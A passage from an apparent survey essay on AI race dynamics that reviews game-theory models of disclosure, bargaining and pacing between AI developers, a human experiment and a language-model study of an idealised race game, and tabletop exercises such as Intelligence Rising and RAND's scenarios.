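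*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) contains a similar example about an attacker and a defender. An AI system that works for the defender learns whether the defender is strong or weak, and can prove it publicly. If the defender is strong, the AI discloses this so that the attacker will hold back. The attacker can therefore infer weakness whenever the AI discloses nothing. On average the defender is worse off than without the AI, even though the AI is trying to help. The paper relates this to the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 point that information can have negative value in strategic interactions. The defender could avoid the loss if the AI could commit in advance to revealing nothing.

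The example depends on disclosures that the other side can check. Without them, a weak party can claim to be strong and provoke the build-up it hoped to deter, as Khrushchev did with his boast. An unsupported claim to be ahead could therefore be worse than silence or a verified result.

The race models also have the players choose their safety levels only once. Secrecy has another drawback when rivals can watch and respond to each other over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that hidden internal capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace.

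### Knowledge in exchange for restraint

Besides deciding whether to disclose capability information, partners may be able to bargain with it. Stafford and Trager model a bargain in which a leader gives a laggard some of its knowledge, and in return the laggard stays out of the race. Their paper, a preliminary draft, takes its title from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which provides civilian nuclear assistance and checks that the recipients aren't building weapons.

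In the model, two states decide in each period whether to pay for research. Research sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes an accident that harms both states. Every discovery brings immediate benefits and has a small chance of being transformative AI. The first state to reach transformative AI receives a continuing benefit, while the other suffers a continuing loss. Neither state knows how many discoveries it will take to reach transformative AI.

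Under the bargain, the laggard does no research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between the two states stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing. The laggard receives tested technology without paying for research or repeating the leader's mistakes. The leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and both face fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

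The size of the gap between the states determines whether they will accept a deal. When the benefits of ordinary discoveries are small, a laggard that is far enough behind stays out of the race with or without a deal. When those benefits are larger and the stakes of transformative AI are high, *The IAEA Solution* finds that rivals can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. In one worked example, both states accept a deal only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, the laggard refuses because it has a good chance of overtaking. If it is three or more behind, the leader refuses because it no longer fears losing.

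High stakes can make the deal easier to reach. If losing the race is only a quarter as bad in that example, no gap produces an agreement, because the leader has too little to fear from a race, even though the laggard would accept a deal at any gap. AI research already earns its developers a great deal of money before any transformative breakthrough, so a laggard is unlikely to stay out without getting something in return. But if ordinary discoveries become valuable enough, no gap leads both sides to accept a deal, so they race.

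A leader could offer the laggard money instead of knowledge, and in some cases only money works. But paying the laggard lets the gap grow until the laggard is too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader could then stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing before it falls that far behind, and a leader that foresees that will stop paying even earlier, so the deal may collapse at the outset. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem by keeping the laggard close enough to race again.

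Stafford and Trager also model the bargain when one side can't monitor the other. If the laggard can do research in secret, some deals fail, but others hold because the breakthrough is probably far off or accidents are damaging. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the two can agree on a fixed schedule of transfers instead. That deal can still break down if the leader has bad luck and finds nothing new, because it may then have nothing left to hand over, and the laggard can't tell this from cheating.

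Their historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology to states that lacked it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between nuclear powers and everyone else, and several could have built weapons within a few years. The final text of 1968 promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

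It is unclear from the treaty's record whether the exchange worked. Stafford and Trager acknowledge evidence that states receiving civilian nuclear help became more likely to seek weapons, but also evidence that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. Alliances and security guarantees also gave states reasons not to seek weapons. In AI, safe knowledge could be harder to separate from dangerous knowledge, since a better method for training a coding assistant may also help to train a system that automates AI research. In the model, the leader deliberately keeps its rival in a position to race, which could be dangerous if the rival later abandoned the deal.

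*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing laboratories that take 18 months to get from automating machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule on how much computing power they use for research would lengthen this to 69 months. The laboratories would slow to the same pace without a rule if each immediately published all its capability findings. None could then get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research because every discovery would advance all of them. The durations are illustrative, not estimates, and come from a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed.

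This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that rivals are most dangerous when they know they are equal. Their teams can still break a tie by cutting safety, while Gan's laboratories can't gain a lead by any means, because they immediately give away whatever they find. Telling a rival that the two sides are level is therefore very different from keeping them level. Actual open releases fall short of Gan's ideal because they come late, laboratories hold some research back, and the findings also reach foreign rivals.

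## Models in which developers watch one another and can slow down

In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders ever fight when a settlement on the same terms would leave both sides better off. He found two main reasons. Leaders know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals don't, and they have an incentive to misrepresent them. They may also be unable to commit to a bargain that both sides prefer. Either problem could keep AI developers racing when all of them would rather slow down. Developers that can watch each other may not need to rely on promises, and two models from 2026 show how quickly they would have to notice what a rival is doing.

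### Why rivals mislead each other

In one of Fearon's examples, two states bargain over $100. Either can start a war, which costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the $100. Each expects $30 from war (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30. But if each is certain of winning, each expects $80 from war and no split satisfies both. At these costs, a deal becomes impossible once the two states' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 140%.

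Developers that don't reach a deal end up in an unrestrained race, and the danger of that race gives them a reason to agree. But two developers that each put their own chance of winning at 80% may still find no terms on which both would slow down. They could compare test results to see who is wrong. Fearon points out that because rivals can always talk, a lack of information can't fully explain their failure to agree, and something must also stop them from telling the truth.

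The side that seems stronger usually gets better terms, so each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and rivals have little reason to believe a claim that a weak side could make just as easily. A side may also hide its strength. Before the war of 1904–05 between Russia and Japan, many Russians held the Japanese military in contempt, and a historian quoted by Fearon suggests that this may have come from the Japanese army's deliberate secrecy. Powell (2006) describes the trade-off facing a state that can't tell how strong its rival is. The more it offers, the more likely the rival is to accept, but the less it keeps. A developer bargaining over a slowdown might likewise exaggerate its lead to win concessions, or conceal it so that rivals don't speed up.

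A rival may have good reason to doubt even a sincere promise. Suppose a chief executive intends to keep to an agreed pace for two years, but the company would gain by speeding up after six months. Its rival has to expect that the executive, or a successor, will want to speed up by then. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies both of Fearon's reasons to states competing to build superintelligence and argues that both, especially the difficulty of committing to a deal, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

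At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

### Stopping for good

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote these remarks and ask what it would take for rivals to stop. In their model, two firms advance at the same constant speed until each chooses to stop, and a firm that stops can never restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. A disaster may end both firms' profits for good, but only while at least one firm is advancing. The rate at which disaster strikes depends on how advanced the leading firm is.

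Suppose each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational. A firm that keeps going raises its profit at a proportional rate, α, but risks losing everything at a hazard rate, λ. Once λ exceeds α, continuing isn't worthwhile even if the rival has stopped. If one firm then stops, the other sees this and stops too. Each can foresee that response, so neither needs to keep going to protect itself, and the race ends without a treaty.

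Fudenberg and Koh then delay the news. When a firm stops, its rival finds out only after a random time, so silence could mean that the other firm is still racing or that the news hasn't arrived. The firm that stops first loses ground in the meantime, and the danger continues. If ω is the rate at which news arrives, so that the average delay is 1/ω, both firms racing forever becomes a possible equilibrium when

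ω < rα / (λ − α + β)

where r is the rate at which firms discount future profits and β is the rate at which a rival's progress erodes them. This formula assumes that the hazard is constant and greater than α.

In their example (r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25), that happens when the average delay exceeds 15 units of time. This is surprisingly long, because disaster occurs after one unit on average. At a delay of 15, the rival has only about a 6% chance of noticing the stop in time. Stopping can still be worthwhile because, if both firms stop, each can expect discounted profits worth 10 times its current rate of profit, compared with 1.2 times if they race forever. Rational rivals who agree about the danger can therefore tolerate long delays in learning that the other has stopped.

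### Doubt about the rival

The result changes when each firm suspects that the other would never stop. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm is either rational or a "crazy" type that races whatever happens. They define trust as the probability each firm assigns to its rival being rational.

When trust is low, both firms race until disaster strikes in every equilibrium, even if both are in fact rational. At intermediate trust, rational firms stop immediately in one equilibrium, and nobody ever stops in another. When trust is high, a firm can gain by stopping first, which limits how often two rational firms can race forever.

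Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can at first make early stopping harder. Rational firms can either stop together at an agreed time, or one can stop first and the other can follow when it finds out. Faster news helps a firm that stops first, because its rival follows sooner. But it weakens an agreement to stop together, because each firm is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped.

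The following figures use the same example with 8.3% trust, and come from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas.

| Average delay in news of a stop | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | Result at 8.3% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 units | 7.3% | 26% | Rational firms may stop together at once, or race forever |
| 1.7 units | 9.5% | 15% | Both race forever |
| 0.33 units | 24% | 6.8% | One firm can stop first and a rational rival will follow |

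With the longest delay, keeping to the agreement is worth 1.51 times current profit and waiting for proof is worth 1.45, so a rational firm stops on time. Cutting the average delay to 1.7 raises the value of waiting to 1.56, and the agreement collapses. Stopping first is still too risky at that delay, because it is worth 0.98 and racing forever is worth 1.18. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only once the average delay falls below about 0.56.

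In the example, faster news can rule out early stopping and later make it possible again only if trust is in a narrow range, between about 7% and 12%. With more trust than that, racing never becomes the only equilibrium as news gets faster. Faster news also doesn't guarantee a good outcome for firms that trust each other very little. At the shortest delay in the table, the probability that two rational firms both race forever could still be up to 66% with 8.3% trust, compared with a limit of about 0.5% with 50% trust.

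The model also assumes that the danger ends when development stops. Fudenberg and Koh consider the case where existing systems stay dangerous. Stopping wouldn't remove that danger, so a firm would stop only if further progress increased it fast enough. A severe but constant hazard wouldn't end the race. A higher constant hazard could even prolong it, because firms that already expect disaster have less of a future to protect.

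### Slowing down to match safety

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm chooses how fast its capability grows, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can adjust its speed or resume after a pause. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capability is above the threshold. Firms that advance together at speed g can therefore stay on the threshold and run no risk. Fudenberg and Koh call this pacing.

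A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. When two firms are level, their profits grow at α − β if both race and at g(α − β) if both pace. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth of their profits, and if the hazard λ is lower than this, racing is worth more than pacing to both firms. The basic model then has no equilibrium in which they stay at the safe pace, because either firm can secure the value of racing whatever the other does.

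A leader that slows to the safe pace reduces its own profit growth by (1 − g)α. If the hazard is above this cutoff, the leader does better by slowing for a while even when the rival behind it keeps racing, so racing all the time is no longer an equilibrium. When the hazard is between the two cutoffs, pacing and racing are both equilibria. Both firms would rather pace, but each will race if it expects the other to.

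Suppose that α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and the hazard above the threshold is always 0.9. The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so both equilibria are possible. Relative to current profit, pacing is worth

1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1 / 2.5 = 0.40

and racing is worth

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ) = 1 / 2.9 = 0.345.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leading firm does slightly worse by slowing down alone. It uses the same profits, but the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, with an equivalent overall effect. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.340, compared with 0.345 if it races too, because a short period of safety does not make up for losing its lead. Each firm therefore needs some reason to expect the other to slow down, and exchanging plans could help provide one.

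The timing of an agreement also matters. If two equally capable firms are already above the safety threshold, an agreement requires them to stop advancing until safety catches up. With the constant hazard of 0.9, stopping is worthwhile only if they are less than about 0.06 units of capability above the threshold. After racing from the threshold for 0.12 units of time, both would rather keep racing.

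### How much secrecy pacing can survive

In the basic model, each firm sees the other's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then add a lag, L, between building an AI system and deploying it, and assume that a rival sees the system only when it is deployed. A firm that secretly speeds up can race for L units of time before its rival can respond, which gives it a lead of L(1 − g). The rival then races too, but never catches up.

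With the numbers above, speeding up in secret is worth

B(L) = (1 − e^(−2.4L)) / 2.4 + e^(−2.4L) / 2.9

The first term covers the period when the rival is still pacing, and the second covers the race that follows. If the lag L is zero, B is 0.345, the ordinary value of racing. B rises towards 0.417 as L grows, and passes 0.40, the value of pacing, when L is about 0.61. Pacing is therefore an equilibrium if L is at most about 0.61, which agrees with Fudenberg and Koh's general result (Proposition 4). Both firms racing remains an equilibrium at any lag.

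The longest lag that pacing can survive depends heavily on the hazard:

| Hazard above the safety threshold | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

A unit of time here is the time a firm needs at full speed to gain one unit of capability, which multiplies its own profit by about 7.4 and cuts its rival's by 63%. Fudenberg and Koh don't convert the units into months, and the example doesn't fit any realistic conversion well. If both firms race, their profits grow 2.7-fold in one unit of time. If that takes a year, the discount rate of 3 means the firms value a dollar of profit a year away at only 5 cents. At a more ordinary discount rate of 10% a year, one unit lasts 30 years and the longest workable lag is 18 years. The lag of 0.61 units therefore can't be read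 as seven months, or as a target for how quickly real developers should report to each other.

A shorter lag makes pacing possible in more cases, so firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using an embedded evaluator such as METR for this. If the lag in the example were 1, an evaluator that cut it to 0.5 would make pacing possible.

Faster information can't undermine an agreement here, because stopping is reversible and both firms are known to be rational. A firm that takes advantage of its rival's restraint can expect a race as soon as the rival finds out. In *Racing to Ruin*, faster information can undermine an agreement because a firm can keep going while its rival stops, and the rival can't punish it by starting again.

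The version with a lag also assumes that a model poses no danger until its developer deploys it. But a developer may use a dangerous model internally for months, or a thief may steal it. Racing in secret would then expose the developer to disaster before it earned any extra profit, so racing would be less tempting, and more dangerous for everyone else, than this version implies.

### Takeoff over 36 months instead of 18

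Gan's model of three competing laboratories measures time in months, though the laboratories don't watch or respond to each other. Each chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research and keeps that share fixed throughout takeoff.

Many of the numbers in Gan's model are inputs. The 18-month takeoff, the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and the number of laboratories come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that racing laboratories put half of theirs into research. The reward for arriving early is set so that they choose exactly that share. Gan uses these inputs to calculate the 69-month takeoff under a common rule and the corresponding 6% chance of catastrophe.

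It also derives how much a delay must reduce the danger for a laboratory to accept it. The total danger over the takeoff is the cumulative hazard, H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A racing laboratory would accept another month of delay only if it reduced H by at least 0.083, whereas laboratories acting together would accept it for a reduction of 0.0025. A racing laboratory requires a larger reduction because it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and because arriving later makes it less likely to win the commercial prize.

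Gan varies the length of takeoff from 9 to 36 months. In each case, removing the competition for the prize eliminates most of the extra risk from racing, provided it is removed before the other incentive to race. The 36-month figures in the comparison below come from making research less productive in Gan's equations, without adjusting the other inputs to fit the longer takeoff. Those inputs include the danger at each level of capability and the speed of safety research.

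| If laboratories spend half their computing power on research | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| AI is halfway through the capability range | Month 15 | Month 32 |
| Time left for the second half | 3 months | 4 months |
| Chance of catastrophe | 75% | About 35% |
| Reduction in H from one more month of delay | 0.083 | About 0.029 |
| Length of takeoff if all of them halve their research share | 22 months | 41 months |

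The longer takeoff is safer because it gives safety research more time before the most capable systems arrive. But another month of delay then brings a smaller benefit, well below the 0.083 that a racing laboratory requires. If the reward for arriving early stayed the same, the laboratories would put 95% of their computing power into research, the most the model allows. Takeoff would then last about 31 months, with a catastrophe risk of about 45%. Racing harder would undo about a quarter of the reduction in risk.

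A longer takeoff also gives partners less extra warning than its length suggests. In Gan's model, AI makes research ten times as productive by the end, and computing power keeps growing, so most of the added time comes early. Doubling the length of the takeoff adds only about a month to the second half of the progress, when most of the danger arises. With either length, a partner who learned of new capabilities six months late would hear that AI had passed the halfway point only after takeoff was over. This result depends on the assumed acceleration, and steadier progress would spread the extra time more evenly.

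### More than two developers, and an unknown hazard

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models have only two firms. Their argument that firms stop in time when they see each other instantly extends to more firms, but their results on delay and trust are for pairs. Suppose a developer has four rivals and thinks each has an independent 90% chance of being willing to stop. The chance that all four are willing is then 66%. In Gan's calibration, a race between two laboratories takes about 28 months and carries a 53% chance of catastrophe. With four laboratories, it takes 15 months and the chance is 81%.

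The models also assume that firms know the hazard. This still allows for a disaster that strikes at an unknown level of technology, as long as everyone agrees how likely each level is to be the one. But the firms never revise their view of the danger, as real developers would.

Suppose the firms in the pacing example think the hazard is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.6. Racing is then worth 0.37 and pacing 0.40, so they prefer to pace. If they race anyway for one unit of time and survive, the probability they assign to a hazard of 1.6 falls to about 20%. Racing is now worth 0.42, which is more than pacing would be worth even if they were still level with safety. The longer they race without a disaster, the weaker their reason to slow down, and they would be right to update this way even if the hazard really was 1.6.

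### Partners who disagree about the danger

In each of these models, the players must hold the same beliefs about the hazard. Fearon follows Harsanyi's argument that rational people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. He recognises that military analysts might draw different conclusions from the same information because the world is complex, but he treats this as a limit on their rationality and leaves it out of his main explanation. In disagreements about AI, too, people often seem to draw different conclusions from the same information.

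*Racing to Ruin* comes closest to modelling disagreement with its "crazy" type, a firm that never stops. Such a firm doesn't need to be irrational. In the paper's main example, a firm that thought the hazard was below 0.25 would prefer racing forever to both firms stopping, and a rival that put the hazard at 1 would be unable to tell it from the "crazy" type. Trust could therefore be read as the chance that the other side sees the danger in the same way. Evidence about the danger could then help an agreement as much as better monitoring, provided that the other side found it convincing.

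In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can have different profits, and each must do better by pacing than by racing. The same test can be applied when developers disagree about the hazard. If developer A thinks the hazard is 0.9 and developer B thinks it is 0.7, A would tolerate a lag of up to 0.61 and B only 0.20. Pacing then requires a lag of 0.20 or less, because the less worried developer is the first to be tempted to race. If B thinks the hazard is only 0.4, it will race even if A can see everything it does.

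Beliefs about takeoff can have a similar effect. Suppose B accepts a hazard of 0.9 but expects each gain in capability to be worth more, so that its α is 3 instead of 2. Its lower cutoff rises from 0.5 to 1, and it would also rather race.

Sharing evidence about the danger could help or hurt. If A convinces B that the hazard is 0.9, pacing becomes possible, but if B convinces A that it is 0.4, both will race. Racing is a bad outcome if B's evidence is wrong. If the evidence is right, neither firm is worse off by its own measure, but the model leaves out the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

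A disagreement doesn't always rule out a deal. If B puts the hazard at 0.4, it values racing at 0.417 and pacing at 0.40, so it would want compensation of at least 0.017 to slow down. A, who puts the hazard at 0.9, gains 0.055 if both pace. A could pay B between 0.017 and 0.055 and leave both better off by their own estimates. Fearon notes that such payments can make almost any dispute divisible. The payments would have to last as long as the slowdown, and A would need to be able to see that B was still pacing.

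But bargaining of this kind gives each side a reason to understate the danger. In Fearon's example with $100, suppose one state thinks war would cost it $40 and the other thinks it would cost only $5. At even odds, the first would accept any share above $10, while the second would insist on more than $45. A developer that is frightened of the race is likewise in the weaker position, so it has a reason to hide its fear, and a less worried developer has a reason to seem harder to convince than it is. If partners bargain over who slows down before they have estimated the danger together, each may therefore report a lower risk than it believes.

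## Experiments and exercises with people and AI models as rivals

People in a 2026 experiment mostly followed their rival's previous move, whereas players in the race models weigh danger against advantage by formula. Raising the maximum danger from 60% to 90% did not measurably change people's choices. Language models in the same game ranged from mostly careful to mostly reckless. Tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies in an invented crisis, are closer to real decisions but have no control group.

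### One round of the race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online, paired them at random and asked each to run a company racing for "technological supremacy". The experiment took about 20 minutes, and 340 people completed it.

In each round, both players choose between safe and unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moves a company one step forward, and an unsafe choice moves it 1.5 steps. Each player also earns a small payment:

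| Player's choice | If the rival chooses safe | If the rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 unit | 0.6 units |
| Unsafe | 2.4 units | 2 units |

Suppose A and B are level, and A chooses unsafe while B chooses safe. A earns 2.4 units and moves half a step ahead, while B earns 0.6. A would also earn more by choosing unsafe if B chose unsafe. A unit is worth only 2p, so these payments matter much less than the prize of 100 units (£2), which goes to whoever is ahead at the end and is split if players tie. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so nobody knows which round will be the last. The race lasts nine rounds on average.

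At the end of the race, a player who wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the player chose the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who chose the unsafe option in half the rounds has a 30% chance of losing everything.

Players could see their rival's previous choice, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. The main unknown was the rival's next move, so this was a race with public information.

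The researchers' formulas give the expected earnings, in units, of a player who makes the same choice in every round:

| Strategy | Against a rival who is always safe | Against a rival who is always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5 |
| Always unsafe, 10% maximum risk | 109 | 61 |
| Always unsafe, 60% maximum risk | 49 | 27 |
| Always unsafe, 90% maximum risk | 12 | 7 |

At 10%, a player does better by always playing unsafe, whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player does better by matching the rival, much as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, where each firm slows down only if it expects the other to.

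But players could change their choice each round, and a lead of half a step wins the whole prize, as a slight lead does in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe round raises expected earnings from 59 units to 103 when the maximum risk is 60%, and to 99 when it is 90%. The first unsafe round is therefore almost as tempting in the most dangerous version.

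### What people responded to

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%. But from the second round on, both groups chose the unsafe option about 56% of the time. At that rate, a winner would have had about a 34% chance of a setback in the 60% group and a 51% chance in the 90% group.

The researchers later added the 10% group, which chose unsafe 64% of the time. Even this modest difference may not be due to the risk alone, because the groups played on different dates and 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

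Participants' general appetite for risk didn't predict whether they chose the unsafe option either. To measure this appetite, the experiment had each participant pick one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70.

The rival's last move was the strongest predictor of a player's choice. A player's odds of choosing unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe. For example, someone who chose unsafe half the time after the rival played safe would choose it about 70% of the time after the rival played unsafe. People who chose unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

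The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, a player's odds of choosing unsafe fell by about a quarter for each step they were ahead. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the researchers left the player's first-round choice out of the analysis. For players who had just chosen unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han found all these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment would need to confirm them.

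If developers behaved like these participants, seeing a rival hold back might do more for safety than agreeing on the size of the danger. But a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so a rival's unsafe choice mattered to the other players only because it threatened their chances of winning the prize. Developers who could all suffer from one company's accident would have more reason to care about the size of the risk.

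### Language models in the same race

The same two researchers also worked on a companion study, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), with language models as the players. The study tested two small OpenAI models, three of Google's Gemini Flash models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played against a copy of itself.

Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Sonnet 5, 33% for Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the Gemini models.

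GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people's average but chose its moves differently. In a statistical model that predicted each choice from the state of the race, the rival's previous move carried 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Sonnet 5 was much more careful, but at 51% it was closer to people in this respect.

People also varied more than Opus 5. Pham and colleagues sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play, and all eleven appeared among people, while Opus 5's records fell into two. Opus 5 chose the unsafe option nearly every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Evolutionary game theory predicts a similar drop, from about 99% unsafe choices to 2%, but people's choices did not come close to matching it.

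The models also followed their prompts closely. In some races, the prompt gave one of six descriptions of the company executive's willingness to take risks. Replacing the most cautious description with the boldest raised the rate of unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A simulated laboratory may therefore do little more than act out the description its designer wrote.

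It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22% of questions about how a move changed the race and 17% about expected earnings. Irrelevant labels also affected its choices. When the letters P and Q replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe", the story around the game affected its choices only if P meant safe, although the rules were the same either way.

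These results are weak evidence of how real institutions would behave. Sixty records of one model are more like one person's habits recorded many times than the decisions of 60 laboratories. A government that used one of these models to simulate a rival could conclude that the rival was careful or reckless depending on which model it picked. Playing against a copy also makes cautious models look better. In the races between copies of either Claude model, both sides nearly always chose safe in the first round, so those races show little about how Claude would respond to a rival that raced from the start. The findings are more relevant to an organisation that lets a model make or recommend such decisions, because the model's own habits would then affect the outcome.

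Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, so adding rivals had no consistent effect. Companies in last place chose it more often than leaders (33% against 20%), as the falling-behind account predicts. With bolder executives, leaders chose it more often, probably because unsafe choices had put them in the lead. For the same reason, it is hard to tell from the human experiment whether a player's position affected their choices or resulted from them.

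### Intelligence Rising

Tabletop exercises let players negotiate, spy and lie. In Intelligence Rising, four teams play AI companies and governments and can take some actions in secret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

Teams repeatedly spied on and deceived each other, and they broke agreements to slow down. No team delayed deploying a system because of safety concerns. The broken agreements fit the theoretical point that a slower pace is hard to maintain when a rival can speed up in secret. But teams could act in secret throughout, so the games can't show whether they would have kept their agreements if nothing could be hidden.

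The facilitators who describe these patterns also designed the game, including how quickly AI would advance and how much safety work would help. Both choices affect whether a pause looks sensible to the players. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that international cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe, but this conclusion may partly reflect rules that make uncoordinated racing dangerous. Players also face no real consequences for their decisions, which probably makes them bolder. All the games took place before the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic, so teams playing today might start with shorter timelines.

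### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND's exercises last two hours and usually put players in the position of senior American officials. Girven, writing for the RAND team, counts 52 sessions across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play, which works out to about 13 people a session. Players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which players respond to information about capabilities and intentions. Players first read intelligence reports that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then learn that a leading American company has passed a performance threshold that it says represents AGI, and that the company wants direct government support. They discuss what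 to recommend to the president, with a facilitator acting as the national security adviser.

Players had to decide whether to believe the Chinese timetable and whether to believe the American company. They all read the same reports, but their recommendations depended on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought was left. Those who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

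Players in the exercise often wanted to give American laboratories more investment, easier energy rules and access to sensitive or classified data. Nobody played China, so the exercise couldn't show how China would react to these measures, or whether talking to it would have changed its plans.

Other scenarios had a similar structure. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs in which players formed a simulated committee of the National Security Council. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), based on ten sessions with 119 participants, proposes better monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread, earlier warning of biological threats and stronger intelligence. Two Moonshots players also wanted the government to become better at assessing AI for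 itself, so this wish came up in quite different crises.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. The three groups met separately, so the sessions show how officials think about a crisis at home but not what they would tell the other two governments.

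The AI Futures Project also ran tabletop exercises and drew on them when it wrote its fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*. Similar outcomes in the exercises and the scenario would not be independent evidence, because the same group designed both.

### Control against realism

| Study | Players | Size | What players know about the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human race experiment | Paired strangers as companies | 340 people | Past moves, earnings, progress and risk |
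| Pham and colleagues | Seven language models, each playing itself | 60 player records per model | The same |
| Intelligence Rising | Four teams as companies and governments | 43 games | Some actions may be secret |
| Two Moonshots | Players as American officials | 6 runs | Scripted intelligence and a company's own claim |

The race experiments can test whether changing one rule alters behaviour, and other researchers can repeat them. But a participant trying to win £2 doesn't answer to investors or voters, can't negotiate, and knows exactly how the risk rises with unsafe choices, which real developers disagree about more than almost anything else.

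In the exercises, players face the uncertainty that matters most in practice, such as whether a company's claim to have built AGI is true. The exercises are useful for finding gaps in a government's plans and responses that a modeller hadn't thought of, but they are much weaker evidence of how often something would happen. When several groups break an agreement, the cause may be human nature, the secrecy rules or a timetable that made waiting look hopeless. A designer who expects a fast takeoff gives players little time, which may lead them to cut corners.

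### Testing what information does

None of these studies compared groups that knew different amounts about their rivals. Pham and colleagues came closest by adding a card that set out a player's own payoffs and risks, but it contained no new information about the rival. With the card, unsafe choices rose from 52% to 61%, though the margins of error overlapped.

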